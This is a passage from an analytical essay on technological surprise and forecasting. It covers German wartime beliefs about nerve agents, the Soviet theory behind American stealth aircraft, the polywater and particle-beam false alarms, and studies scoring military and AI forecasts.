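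Silence about DDT may have strengthened Germany's belief that its enemies had nerve agents, but it cannot have started it. DDT did not reach American laboratories until 1942, and SIPRI writes that Germany, acting on this mistaken belief, was already struggling to build nerve agent factories by 1940, when it was threatening to invade Britain.

The Germans misread other clues as well. When they captured Allied gas masks containing specially treated charcoal, they suspected a new class of poison, but the Allies were preoccupied with a gas that both sides knew. The Germans also thought the Soviet Union must have developed nerve agents, because it had a long-established school in the relevant branch of chemistry. This was mirror-imaging too, since it assumed that chemists with similar knowledge would have made the same accidental discovery. Hitler evidently did not share this belief when he spoke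 of a monopoly.

The chemist Frank Dinan doubts that Ambros believed it either. He said in an interview for HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* that he had searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no reference to tabun. The patent was secret, and Dinan argues that Ambros, as a member of I.G. Farben's board, must have known this. He concludes that Ambros deliberately misled Hitler, and that Speer brought Ambros to the meeting to do so.

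Dinan's search is good evidence that Ambros was wrong about 1902, but it does not show that he was lying. Other Germans made the same mistake about the Allies. If Ambros had lied, he also had a strong motive to say so at his trial, because he could have claimed to have tricked Hitler into not using gas. But when his lawyer asked whether his point of view had been "objective", he told the tribunal that it had. The judges accepted that he "may be credited" with helping to dissuade Hitler.

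### Why Germany did not use nerve agents

The mistaken belief can explain German restraint for only part of the war. Legro (2000) points out in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that at the start, Germany did not have many of its latest agents in a form it could deliver. It was also winning without them. Its early campaigns depended on fast-moving armoured columns, and gas would have contaminated ground that German troops had to cross.

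The belief could have mattered most from 1943, when Germany had tabun and was losing the war. By then Germany had good reason to fear retaliation with older gases. Allied bombers could reach its cities, and even in 1945, 25 million Germans had no gas mask. Speer testified after the war that sensible army officers thought gas warfare "utterly insane" because of Allied air superiority. The Allies planned to answer any German use of gas against the Normandy landings within 48 hours, with two raids, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas. They had mustard gas and phosgene, a choking agent, for such attacks. Dinan is right that the Allies could not have replied with nerve agents, but the older gases could still have killed a great many people.

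The Germans overestimated this threat as well. Kleber and Birdsell write that when President Roosevelt promised swift retaliation in 1942, the United States could not have carried it out. From the autumn of 1943 it had 14 days' supply of gas munitions for aircraft in Europe. That was a serious threat, but much less than the Germans feared. SIPRI reports that they thought the Allies could inflict enormous loss of life throughout Germany over an extended period. This overestimate probably did more to deter them than the idea that the Allies might also have tabun.

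Germany was also short of protective equipment for its troops, and by 1944 it relied increasingly on horses for transport. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, reportedly said after his capture that the danger to these horses was a strong reason not to start a gas war. Brown considers fear of retaliation a less important restraint than the fact that armies had never fully accepted gas as a normal weapon.

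Mustard gas injured Hitler in 1918, and some writers trace his reluctance to use chemical weapons to that experience. The History.com article *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* finds little or no solid evidence for the connection. Accounts of his last months conflict. SIPRI cites inconclusive evidence that he authorised chemical weapons, alongside claims that he repeatedly refused advisers who recommended them.

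The restraint of other countries in the war suggests that Germany would probably have held back even without the rumour about nerve agents. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did not use gas against Germany, and Japan did not wage gas warfare against the United States. SIPRI attributes their restraint to supply problems, fear of ordinary retaliation and military doubts about gas.

In May 1943 Ambros countered the one argument for gas warfare that applied only to nerve agents, which was that Germany alone had them. His answer did not settle the matter, although HistoryNet describes Hitler leaving the meeting abruptly, "and that was the end of it". Ambros testified that the conference also covered an army plan to expand tabun production, which was dropped only some months later. In August 1944 Speer called him in again because the advocates of gas warfare, whom Ambros named as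 Joseph Goebbels, Martin Bormann and Robert Ley, had renewed their proposal. Ambros's warning may have helped Speer resist them, but it probably reinforced a decision against using gas that Germany had strong reasons to make anyway.

### What else the silence could have meant

If German analysts did draw conclusions from American silence, they were reasoning as Flyorov had about fission, with the same risk that the silence had another cause. Suppose an analyst thought the Americans were twice as likely to have a secret insecticide as a secret nerve agent. If either would certainly have stopped publication, the silence should make the analyst more confident that the Americans were hiding something, but the odds between the two should stay at two to one.

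To choose between the explanations, the analyst needs evidence that would look different under each of them:

| Possible reason for the silence | What to look for elsewhere |
|---|---|
| A secret nerve agent | Antidotes in front-line medical kits; soldiers trained to recognise the symptoms |
| A secret insecticide | An unfamiliar insect powder in captured stores; prisoners who have used it |
| Chemists moved to other war work | Fewer papers in unrelated branches of chemistry; the same chemists working elsewhere |

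Germany's most practical second source of evidence would have been captured medical supplies and the questioning of prisoners. An army that intended to use nerve agents would have to protect its own men from leaks and retaliation, and those preparations are difficult to hide from an enemy who takes prisoners. Finding no antidotes would not have ruled out a weapon still in the laboratory, and Germany would have needed a spy to detect one. But finding an insect powder would have given the Germans a harmless explanation that they could test, since they already knew about DDT.

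In October 1943 a British raid on Kassel killed more than 5,000 people, and many of the bodies turned blue, orange and green. The Germans at first assumed that the bombers had dropped poison gas and began preparing to retaliate. German doctors then carried out post-mortems, which showed that the attackers had not used gas. Most of the victims had suffocated in the fires from carbon monoxide and lack of oxygen.

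## Stealth aircraft and the Soviet theory published in 1962

A stealth aircraft has a shape and coatings that send very little radar energy back to the radar searching for it. The United States developed the first ones in the 1970s and 1980s, with help from a theory that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in Moscow in 1962. Unlike tabun, which Germany kept secret from the start, the theory was openly published, and the United States, rather than the Soviet Union, recognised that it could lead to stealth aircraft.

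### How far away a radar can detect an aircraft

An aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, measures in square metres how strongly it reflects radar back to the source. Radio waves spread out on their way to the aircraft, so the energy that reaches it falls with the square of the distance *R*. The echo spreads out on its way back and weakens by the same factor. The power that the radar receives is therefore proportional to σ/*R*⁴. Since a radar needs some minimum power to detect an aircraft, its maximum detection range is proportional to the fourth root of σ.

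This rule makes small improvements almost worthless. The table is for a radar that detects an ordinary bomber at 300 km and a bomber that flies straight towards the radar at 900 km/h.

| Reduction in radar cross-section | Detection range | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 km | 20 minutes |
| 10-fold | 169 km | 11 minutes |
| 100-fold | 95 km | 6 minutes |
| 10,000-fold | 30 km | 2 minutes |

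In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out to achieve the 10,000-fold reduction in radar cross-section shown in the last row. The historian Peter Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, notes that an aircraft physically 10,000 times smaller would be the size of a gnat. Cutting the cross-section that much would reduce each radar's range tenfold and the area it covers 100-fold, so the defender would need roughly 100 times as many radars to watch the same territory.

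### What Ufimtsev worked out

When a radar wave strikes metal, it drives electric currents across the surface, and those currents radiate the echo. Physicists already had an approximate method for calculating this echo, called physical optics. They treated each lit patch as part of an endless flat sheet and assumed that no current flowed on the shadowed side. The method works well for the strong reflection from a broad panel but fails within about one wavelength of an edge, where the real current differs from the assumed one.

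Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, divided the current into a "uniform" part, which physical optics already covered, and a "nonuniform" part, which arises from edges, bends and points. He did not try to calculate the nonuniform current directly. The German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld had found an exact solution for a wave striking an endless metal wedge, and Ufimtsev worked out what physical optics would predict for the same wedge. The difference between the two answers had to come from the edge:

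*edge contribution = exact solution for the wedge − physical optics solution for the wedge*

He then treated the rim of a real object as a chain of short wedges and added their contributions to the physical optics result. For strips and discs, he also included waves that travel from one edge to another and scatter again.

For a cone pointing straight at the radar, Ufimtsev found that physical optics gave a cross-section tens of decibels below the measured one, or at least 100 times too small. The missing echo came mainly from the sharp rim at the base. Stealth designers face the same problem because they tilt an aircraft's surfaces to reflect radar away from its source, which leaves the edges to produce much of the remaining echo. A 100-fold error in the cross-section would make their estimate of the detection range wrong by a factor of about three.

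### Overholser's program

The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated the book in 1971, as part of a wider effort to translate Soviet technical literature, and approved it for public release. One of its readers was Denys Overholser, a mathematician and radar specialist at the Skunk Works, the Lockheed division that built secret aircraft. Rich, who then headed the Skunk Works, writes in his memoir *Skunk Works* that Overholser came to him with the idea in April 1975.

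Overholser proposed dividing an aircraft into thousands of flat triangles, calculating the echo from each and adding up the results. He and Bill Schroeder, a retired colleague, wrote a program called Echo 1 in five weeks. The F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *Project Harvey* credits Schroeder with the idea of using only flat surfaces. Rich explains that they had little choice, because the computers of 1975 could not do the extra calculations for curves.

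By May they had a design shaped like an arrowhead, which they named the Hopeless Diamond. Overholser predicted that its cross-section would be 1,000 times smaller than that of the D-21 drone, the smallest the division had achieved. A radar would have to be more than five times closer to detect it than to detect the D-21. On 14 September 1975 Lockheed tested wooden models of the two side by side, and the result matched the prediction. Engineers could now compare shapes on a computer and build only the best ones.

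Rich's account is lively but careless. He describes Ufimtsev's work as a forty-page paper published nine years earlier, and *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*, in The Moscow Times, accordingly dates it to 1966. The Air Force translation lists its source as a 243-page book from 1962. Rich also takes credit for backing the project early, but Westwick writes that Skunk Works managers refused to pay for a key experiment and that a manager elsewhere in Lockheed rescued it.

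### From Have Blue to the F-117

The Pentagon wanted stealth because Soviet air defences had become more dangerous. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Israel lost 109 aircraft in 18 days, mostly to radar-guided missiles and anti-aircraft guns. DARPA invited five companies to propose designs but left out Lockheed, whose earlier work on reducing radar echoes was too secret for most Pentagon officials to know about. Lockheed persuaded DARPA to let it compete. *The Advent of Stealth*, a chronology by Pioneers of Stealth, an association of people who worked on the programme, says that Lockheed met the target figures in the spring of 1975 and Northrop two months later.

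After testing large models from both companies, DARPA chose Lockheed to build two small demonstrators under the name Have Blue. Their angular shape made them unstable, so they depended on computers that corrected the controls faster than a pilot could. Both aircraft crashed, though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer Whose Work Led to the F-117* reports that stealth did not cause either accident. In November 1978, Lockheed won the contract for the F-117, an attack aircraft that first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983.

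The Pentagon had raised the programme to its highest level of secrecy in 1976. It admitted in 1980 that it was working on stealth, but did not disclose the F-117 until November 1988. In January 1991 F-117s attacked Baghdad without Iraq's radars detecting them, and the United States lost none of them in the Gulf War.

Despite the secrecy, Soviet observers knew of the programme by 1975 from American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*, Westwick writes. That was about eight years before the F-117 entered service, but they still had to find out how well stealth worked. Published estimates of the cross-section of the B-2, Northrop's later stealth bomber, varied too widely to be of much use to an air defence planner, from 5 square metres to 0.000001. By the fourth-root rule, a radar that could detect an aircraft with the larger cross-section at 300 km would detect one with the smaller at about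 6 km.

Soviet military theorists saw what stealth could mean for warfare sooner than the Americans did. They combined it with precision-guided weapons in a concept they called the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which they expected to change how wars were fought. American analysts learned of the wider implications partly by reading the Soviet theorists.

### Why the Soviet Union did not pursue the idea

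The Soviet armed forces knew of Ufimtsev, who worked at the Defence Ministry's main radar institute. A Soviet publisher still printed his book, even though its foreword says that some of the results "are of interest for radar".

Many outlets, including the EurAsian Times (2026), say the authorities allowed publication because they saw no significant military or economic value in the work. This is hard to accept literally, because anyone who read the foreword could see a connection with radar. Officials may instead have thought the work was relevant to radar but harmless to publish, because it dealt only with simple shapes and American scientists were publishing on similar problems. Without a record of the decision, both explanations are guesses.

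Another common claim is that the Soviet military ignored the theory. In *Soviet Origins of Stealth?*, a discussion on an aviation history forum, Dilandu argues that the military showed little interest because it considered effective stealth beyond the technology of the time. A forum post is weak evidence about Soviet decisions, but such a judgement would have been correct in 1962.

The Soviet Union also had less to gain from a costly, ungainly aircraft that could evade radar, because its bombers faced much weaker air defences than American bombers did. Soviet air defences were the densest in the world. By Rich's count, the Soviet Union had 15 types of surface-to-air missile system defending its cities and important sites in 1975, while the United States had two to protect its bases.

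American institutions nearly missed the opportunity too. Four years passed between the translation and Overholser's visit to Rich. Kelly Johnson, the founder of the Skunk Works, crumpled up the Hopeless Diamond proposal and told Rich it would never get off the ground. Westwick writes that Lockheed's insistence on putting aerodynamics first had suppressed earlier work on stealth. In the Air Force, Major Ken Staten looked for senior officers to support stealth and at first found almost none. The United States had an advantage in DARPA, whose technical managers were looking for a way past Soviet radar and could pay companies to try one.

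### How much the book mattered

Many accounts treat the book as the origin of stealth. Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026), a tribute published after Overholser's death, traces Echo 1 and the F-117 to his reading of a translated Soviet paper. The National Academies classify stealth as a breakthrough surprise and say its development "was based on" a Soviet physicist's work.

Sandboxx's *The birth of stealth* calls this an oversimplification, because American companies had worked on aircraft with small radar echoes, such as Convair's Kingfish, before the book appeared. Smithsonian magazine's *Stealth Before Stealth* describes earlier projects run by organisations that seldom spoke to one another. From the 1950s the US military paid for research on radar scattering, notably at universities in Michigan and Ohio, and in the 1960s engineers used the results to make missile warheads harder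 to detect. Dilandu goes further and says that Lockheed used Ufimtsev's book only to check its progress on Echo 1. That contradicts Rich, who had no obvious reason to give a Soviet scientist credit that belonged to his own staff.

Northrop's success shows that a company could do without Echo 1 and flat panels, but not that it could do without Ufimtsev's theory. Northrop looks like the best evidence that Americans could have managed without him, because it had set up its own radar physics group in the early 1960s, preferred curved surfaces to flat ones, and reached DARPA's target only two months after Lockheed. But Westwick writes that the American teams, "especially at Northrop", recognised the theory as a major breakthrough and used it.

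The stronger argument is that DARPA and the Air Force began the stealth programme in 1974, before Overholser took the book to Rich. The United States would almost certainly have tried to build a stealth aircraft without the book. The theory gave designers more accurate predictions for shapes with very small radar echoes, which probably saved them much trial and error with models.

### What a reader could have concluded in 1962

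A Western analyst who read the book when it came out would have found a better way to calculate echoes from strips, discs, cylinders, cones and thin wires, but nothing about aircraft. Ufimtsev wrote in his conclusion that existing results could already solve some harder problems, such as a cone with its tip cut off and an endless cylinder with a polygonal cross-section. The flat-sided cylinder points towards the F-117 only in hindsight. The cone resembles a missile warhead, so the analyst might well have warned that the Soviet Union could learn to design warheads that were difficult to detect. That warning would have been sensible, since American engineers were about to use their own scattering research for the same purpose.

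The book also did not stand out from other research. Ufimtsev cited numerous American papers, including several on radar echoes from cones. In the same year, the American mathematician Joseph Keller published a rival theory of how edges scatter waves. *High-Frequency Techniques in Diffraction Theory* (Pelosi, Rahmat-Samii and Volakis, 2013) celebrates both works as fundamental. An analyst who warned about every advance of this kind would have raised many false alarms.

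The theory was hard to apply to aircraft because it required so much arithmetic. For example, calculating the echo of an aircraft represented by 2,000 panels, from 360 directions and at ten radar frequencies, takes 7.2 million panel calculations. At one a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 60 years to assess a single shape. A computer performing 1,000 a second would finish in two hours, so the designer could try another shape the same day. Even a shape with a very small echo would have been of little use without the flight-control computers that kept Have Blue stable.

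A military use for a theory can therefore remain impractical for years until a second technology catches up. An analyst in 1962 could most usefully have warned that the theory might lead to aircraft that radar could barely detect, if computers became powerful enough to apply it to complicated shapes and to fly the resulting aircraft. Analysts would then have needed to watch the price and speed of computers and progress in automatic flight control, which a specialist who read only papers on radar scattering could easily have missed.

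Soviet analysts could have made the same forecast about the United States. The American translation in 1971 was only a faint indicator, because the Air Force translated so much Soviet work. If it had prompted them to reconsider what computers could do, they would have been four years ahead of Overholser and 12 years ahead of the F-117's entry into service.

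## False alarms and failed forecasts of military technology

Fission, nerve agents and stealth all led to real weapons, but governments have also acted on mistaken discoveries and on weapons that did not exist. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that it can be hard to tell a breakthrough from an error when the first reports appear. Two false alarms in the United States during the Cold War concerned polywater, which was a false scientific result, and a Soviet particle-beam weapon, which was a wrong explanation of a real installation.

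### Polywater

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet town of Kostroma, condensed water vapour inside hair-thin glass tubes and found tiny amounts of an oily liquid. According to Slate (2013), he calculated that it was 40% denser than water and ten times as viscous. Boris Deryagin, an eminent chemist in Moscow, took over the research and presented it in England in 1966. He came to believe that the liquid was the most stable form of water.

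Hardly anyone in the West was interested at first in the liquid later called polywater. The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* credits the US Office of Naval Research with changing that. In 1968 the regular summaries of European research that the office received began to mention the liquid, and in February 1969 it held a conference for American scientists only. Technology warning had worked as intended, since routine reading of foreign science had turned up an unusual result early.

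In June 1969 a team led by Ellis Lippincott, a chemist at the University of Maryland, reported in the journal *Science* which infrared frequencies the liquid absorbed. Each substance has its own pattern, and the liquid's matched none of the roughly 100,000 on record. The team proposed that the water molecules had linked into a honeycomb, and named the substance polywater.

Scientists published nearly 100 papers on polywater in 1970. Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) reports that the CIA was monitoring Soviet work by 1969, and that the Wall Street Journal said the Pentagon was paying to push American polywater technology ahead of the Soviet Union's. CIA officers also questioned Robert Stromberg, one of Lippincott's co-authors, after Deryagin stayed at his house. Officials worried about a Soviet lead even though nobody had identified an important military use for polywater.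 The suggested uses included lubricants, antifreeze and removing salt from seawater.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), as DARPA was then called, gave Tyco Laboratories $75,000 to mass-produce polywater. *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* (Lippincott, 1971) records that ARPA also funded a $103,340 contract at the University of Maryland. According to *Distillations*, the whole episode cost millions of research dollars.

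Scientists had good reason to doubt polywater from the beginning. If it were more stable than ordinary water, the water in the world's rocks and soils should have turned into it long ago. Stromberg and others used this argument in 1969 to answer a physicist who feared that polywater might escape and convert the oceans. The argument also counted against Deryagin's claim that polywater was the most stable form of water.

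Denis Rousseau, a young scientist at Bell Labs, found sodium, potassium and chloride in his polywater samples. After a game of handball he wrung the sweat out of his T-shirt and measured the sweat's infrared pattern, which almost matched polywater's. *Science* published his results in January 1971. Rousseau later told Slate that Deryagin had mentioned sodium contamination in his original paper, but in a journal that then appeared only in Russian.

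Tyco ran another test using deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. Two bonded atoms vibrate at a frequency proportional to √(*k*/*μ*), where *k* is the stiffness of the bond and *μ* = *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) combines the two masses. *μ* is about 0.94 for oxygen and hydrogen and about 1.78 for oxygen and deuterium, so deuterium should slow the vibration by about 27%. If the infrared pattern had come from water molecules, it should have shifted noticeably, but it did not change at all.

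Sweat, the best-remembered explanation for anomalous water, does not account for every sample. London South Bank University notes that some samples contained only silica, the main ingredient of glass. Battelle's *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* (1972), the final report on another ARPA contract, concludes that most of the material came out of the glass or was residue left by the water. Battelle's chemists had to wash 500 tubes 15 times before they stopped finding a measurable residue.

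The Maryland contract began on 1 February 1971, just after Rousseau's paper appeared and ten months after Lippincott told a conference that he was having trouble repeating his own results. By then the work was also a way to settle the question, though the timing makes it look wasteful. In August Lippincott reported that a polymer of water was "extremely unlikely". He had also found his samples contaminated with a salt of an acid that his laboratory had used in unrelated work two years earlier. In 1973 Deryagin accepted that impurities were the cause, according to Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973).

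This false alarm was relatively cheap. The experiment needed little more than water, glass tubes and patience, so sceptics could test the claim themselves, and some of the research the Pentagon funded produced evidence against it.

### The Soviet particle beam

A charged-particle beam weapon would accelerate particles such as protons to nearly the speed of light and aim them at a missile. On 2 May 1977 the American trade magazine Aviation Week (1977) reported that the Soviet Union was developing one, and warned in an editorial that the weapon might soon neutralise the entire American ballistic missile force. Major General George Keegan, who had led Air Force intelligence until that January, was the main advocate of this view and had spent about two years trying to convince the rest of the government.

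Keegan's evidence came largely from satellite observations of a site near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) compares how Keegan and his supporters interpreted those observations with what visitors learned at the site in September 1992. The site was for testing nuclear rocket engines, in which a reactor heats hydrogen and expels it to produce thrust.

| What American intelligence detected | How Keegan's side explained it | What it was |
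|---|---|---|
| A building 700 feet long with concrete walls 10 feet thick | Housing for an accelerator and its power supply | A building for testing reactors |
| Underground steel spheres about 18 metres wide | Chambers to capture energy from nuclear explosions | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Supplies for the tubes that carried the beam | Rocket propellant |
| Rings of sensors around the site | Instruments for tracking the beam | Radiation monitors |
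| Large hydrogen flames | Energy released in beam tests | Rocket exhaust |

Most experts who examined the evidence did not believe Keegan. *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (Robinson, 1977), the magazine's main report, describes a panel of Air Force scientific advisers that met for three days and rejected nearly everything. Keegan then recruited younger physicists, who concluded within a few months that Soviet scientists had already overcome each of the panel's objections.

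Keegan's supporters accused the panel of arrogance. Some of its members had worked on Seesaw, an abandoned American project to build a beam weapon, and the supporters thought these physicists assumed that the Russians would fail because the Americans had. The magazine noted that Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, had dismissed the idea of a 3,000-mile rocket in 1945, and that within eight years the United States had begun a huge effort to build one.

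This was a fair worry. The Chemical Warfare Service had reasoned much the same way in 1942 when it dismissed reports of German nerve agents, but in 1977 the doubters were right. Expert scepticism is therefore a poor guide on its own, because experts doubt real breakthroughs as well as imaginary ones.

A better objection was that the weapon required success in seven areas of high-energy physics. Daniel Graham, a former director of the DIA, said that one worst-case assumption may be right, but a conclusion that depends on a whole group of them never is. "Never" is too strong, but the chance that all the assumptions hold can fall quickly as more are added. If Soviet scientists had a 70% chance of success in each of the seven areas, and the chances were independent, they would have had about an 8% chance (0.7⁷) of succeeding in all of them. Even at 90% each, the chance would be only 48%. Neither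 figure includes the risk of failing to combine the parts into a weapon.

The sceptics did not find the right answer either. They and the CIA's advisers came up with about 20 other explanations, including a site for testing commercial reactors, which was fairly close. But Pike found no sign that anyone had proposed a nuclear rocket. The United States had ended its own nuclear rocket programme before the Soviet tests began, the Soviet Union had not announced one, and such a rocket had no obvious mission. More photographs of hydrogen tanks could not have settled the argument while the correct explanation was missing from the list. The Soviet Union also timed its reactor tests for periods when American imaging satellites could not see them.

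President Carter, his defence secretary and the CIA all publicly rejected the claim within weeks, but Pike argues that the furore still gave the government the political impetus to expand its own research. Work began on a large chemical laser in 1978, on a targeting system in 1979 and on large optics in 1980. These projects later became the basis of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. The alarm clearly remained influential after the official denials, though it is difficult to say how much of this spending was due to Keegan, since the projects were for lasers and the United States already had other reasons to want them.

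The alarm lasted for 15 years because no outsider could inspect the site. The rumour also reached the Soviet Union, where some young Russian scientists in the 1980s were reportedly thrilled to be sent to Semipalatinsk, expecting to work on "Keegan's beam", and were disappointed to find that it did not exist. Their expectation had some basis, since scientists had used another reactor there to test ideas for lasers.

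### Scoring forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead

To find out how often forecasters are wrong, someone has to collect a set of forecasts and score them all, not just look at famous mistakes. Kott and Perconti (2018), who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, did this in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* for predictions made in the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020.

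The review took 81 forecasts from a think-tank report, a news magazine article, an Army study, a book by a defence analyst and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Typical forecasts were that a robotic vehicle would serve as a scout and that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. The review left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air systems, and anything too vague or too secret to judge. It also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available".

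Ten senior Army scientists then used open sources to judge the statements. Each scored those within their expertise from 0 (entirely false) to 1 (entirely true), and every statement received at least four scores. A forecast was a complete hit if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had built a working system and qualified it through tests, had put one on sale, or was using one, even experimentally. It counted even if the armed forces had not bought the system in quantity. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable scientists.

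The average score was 0.76. Sixty-six of the 81 forecasts (81%) were at least half right, a looser measure, and 72 (89%) met the loosest measure by pointing to a field where research had advanced and was still active.

Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical effects. The 38 statements on sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 on weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Weapons fired at targets in plain view scored lowest, at 0.50. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found the same split, with about 80% correct for computers and communications and less than 50% for everything else. Its author thought this was because computing already showed steady trends in cost and performance in 1967.

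These scores are encouraging, but they probably overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Some of the predictions were easy, such as that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Others contradicted each other, such as the forecasts that aircraft would carry laser weapons and that they would not, so at least one was bound to do well. The judges were also Army scientists, and forecasts of this kind justify Army research.

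The definition of a hit matters even more. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that found only 14% of technology forecasts correct at horizons of more than ten years. That study counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date. A technology predicted to arrive in 20 years therefore had to arrive in 14 to 26 years. If it arrived in ten, Fye and colleagues would have counted a miss, but Kott and Perconti would have counted a hit. This error matters to someone trying to avoid technological surprise, because the technology arrives ten years before they expect it.

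Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not look for important technologies that nobody on their list had predicted, which is the most serious gap in their study. The 81 forecasts earned about 62 points, for an accuracy score of 0.76. That score would be the same whether 70 new technologies mattered by 2020, in which case the forecasters may have caught most of them, or 300 did, in which case they missed most.

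### Forecasts of artificial intelligence

Many recent AI forecasts give a number for a specific date, so their timing can be tested. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about advanced AI, scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. He found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, made the worst errors. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic.

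Todd's own forecasts for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, show the size of the error. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A defence planner who relied on his forecast would have had 13 months to prepare instead of the expected five years or so.

The experts' forecasts were even less accurate for original mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

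He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread what early gains meant. If progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%.

Other reviews of forecasts are more favorable. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath against a result of 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

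Some forecasters also overestimated the speed of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid development, estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

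"Almost everyone" is therefore an exaggeration, but Todd's main finding still fits badly with the idea that information technology is easy to forecast. Forecasters mostly knew which abilities AI would gain but were often wrong about when, and lead time depends on the timing.

AI may itself improve forecasting. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on conventional questions, such as who will win an election, but that their performance on other kinds of question is still unclear. Somebody also has to think of the right question. If someone had asked a superb forecaster in 1977 whether Semipalatinsk was a beam weapon site, the forecaster could have answered "probably not", and officials would still not have known about the rockets.

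### Preparing to adapt instead

If forecasts are unreliable about dates and omit whatever nobody thought of, a state might do better to spend its money on recovering quickly from surprise. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues for this in *Driving in the Dark* (2011). He expects predictions about national security to keep failing and wants governments to plan for this by making decisions faster, choosing versatile equipment and building more of it for short service lives. Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer, reaches a similar conclusion from military history in *On Flexibility* (2011). One of his cases is how German air defences recovered after British chaff blinded their radar.

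The argument for general preparedness over specific defences is strongest when there are many possible threats and each is unlikely. Suppose planners fear ten new weapons, each with a 5% chance of appearing, and a defence against each costs $1 billion. Buying all ten defences would cost $10 billion, and on average only half of one would be needed. They would not stop an eleventh weapon that nobody had imagined. If the state instead spent $3 billion on skilled engineers, spare factory capacity and quick procurement, it could use them against whichever weapon appeared. It would also lose less to false alarms, since engineers hired because of polywater could work on something else. Officials would not have to persuade a sceptical minister that a particular weapon was coming.

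All of this assumes that the state can respond before the damage is done. A major American weapon takes about 20 years to procure, and the underlying science can take another ten or more, according to Kott and Perconti. Danzig's proposals are meant to shorten these delays, but some capabilities depend on knowledge that people acquire slowly.

In Bar's example from the Second World War, American intelligence on Japan relied almost entirely on intercepted messages, but the services had only a handful of Japanese linguists, and until 1937 they had just one. After Pearl Harbor they could collect far more messages, but couldn't use them until someone could translate them. Suspicion of Americans of Japanese origin made recruiting linguists even harder. In Bar's view, extra money can shorten this kind of delay only marginally.

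Bar sees the same pattern in Israel after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Israel failed to foresee the attack, but it had spent years gathering detailed intelligence on Hamas in Gaza and Hezbollah in Lebanon, and it recovered quickly against both. It knew much less about the Houthis in Yemen and took far longer to learn how to deal with them. Since one country faced all three in the same war, the comparison is good evidence that fast adaptation depends on earlier preparation. His examples concern intelligence, but an army without radar engineers or a trained missile force would face the same problem.

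This reply weakens the case for giving up on prediction. Somebody has to decide years in advance which languages to teach and which kinds of engineer to train, and that decision is itself a forecast. It is an undemanding one because it requires only the general direction of change, not an exact date, and Kott and Perconti found forecasters reasonably good at predicting direction. The US Air Force, for example, was ready to detect the first Soviet nuclear test even though the official estimate of its date was wrong.

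## Searching the scientific literature by machine

The US Navy learned of polywater through summaries of European research, and Lockheed learned of Ufimtsev's theory through an Air Force translation. Science has since grown too large for readers to cover this way. In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) counted almost 2.9 million papers from 2018 in Scopus, a commercial index. Spending one minute on each abstract would occupy 24 people full-time for a year, and spending an hour on each paper would occupy more than 1,400.

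Governments have tried to automate the first part of the search through bibliometric monitoring, which uses computers to find patterns in papers and patents that may point to an important new field.

### From millions of papers to a short list

An analyst first needs a large collection of publications. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has one, which supports the online Map of Science run by its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Documentation* puts the collection at more than 287 million publications.

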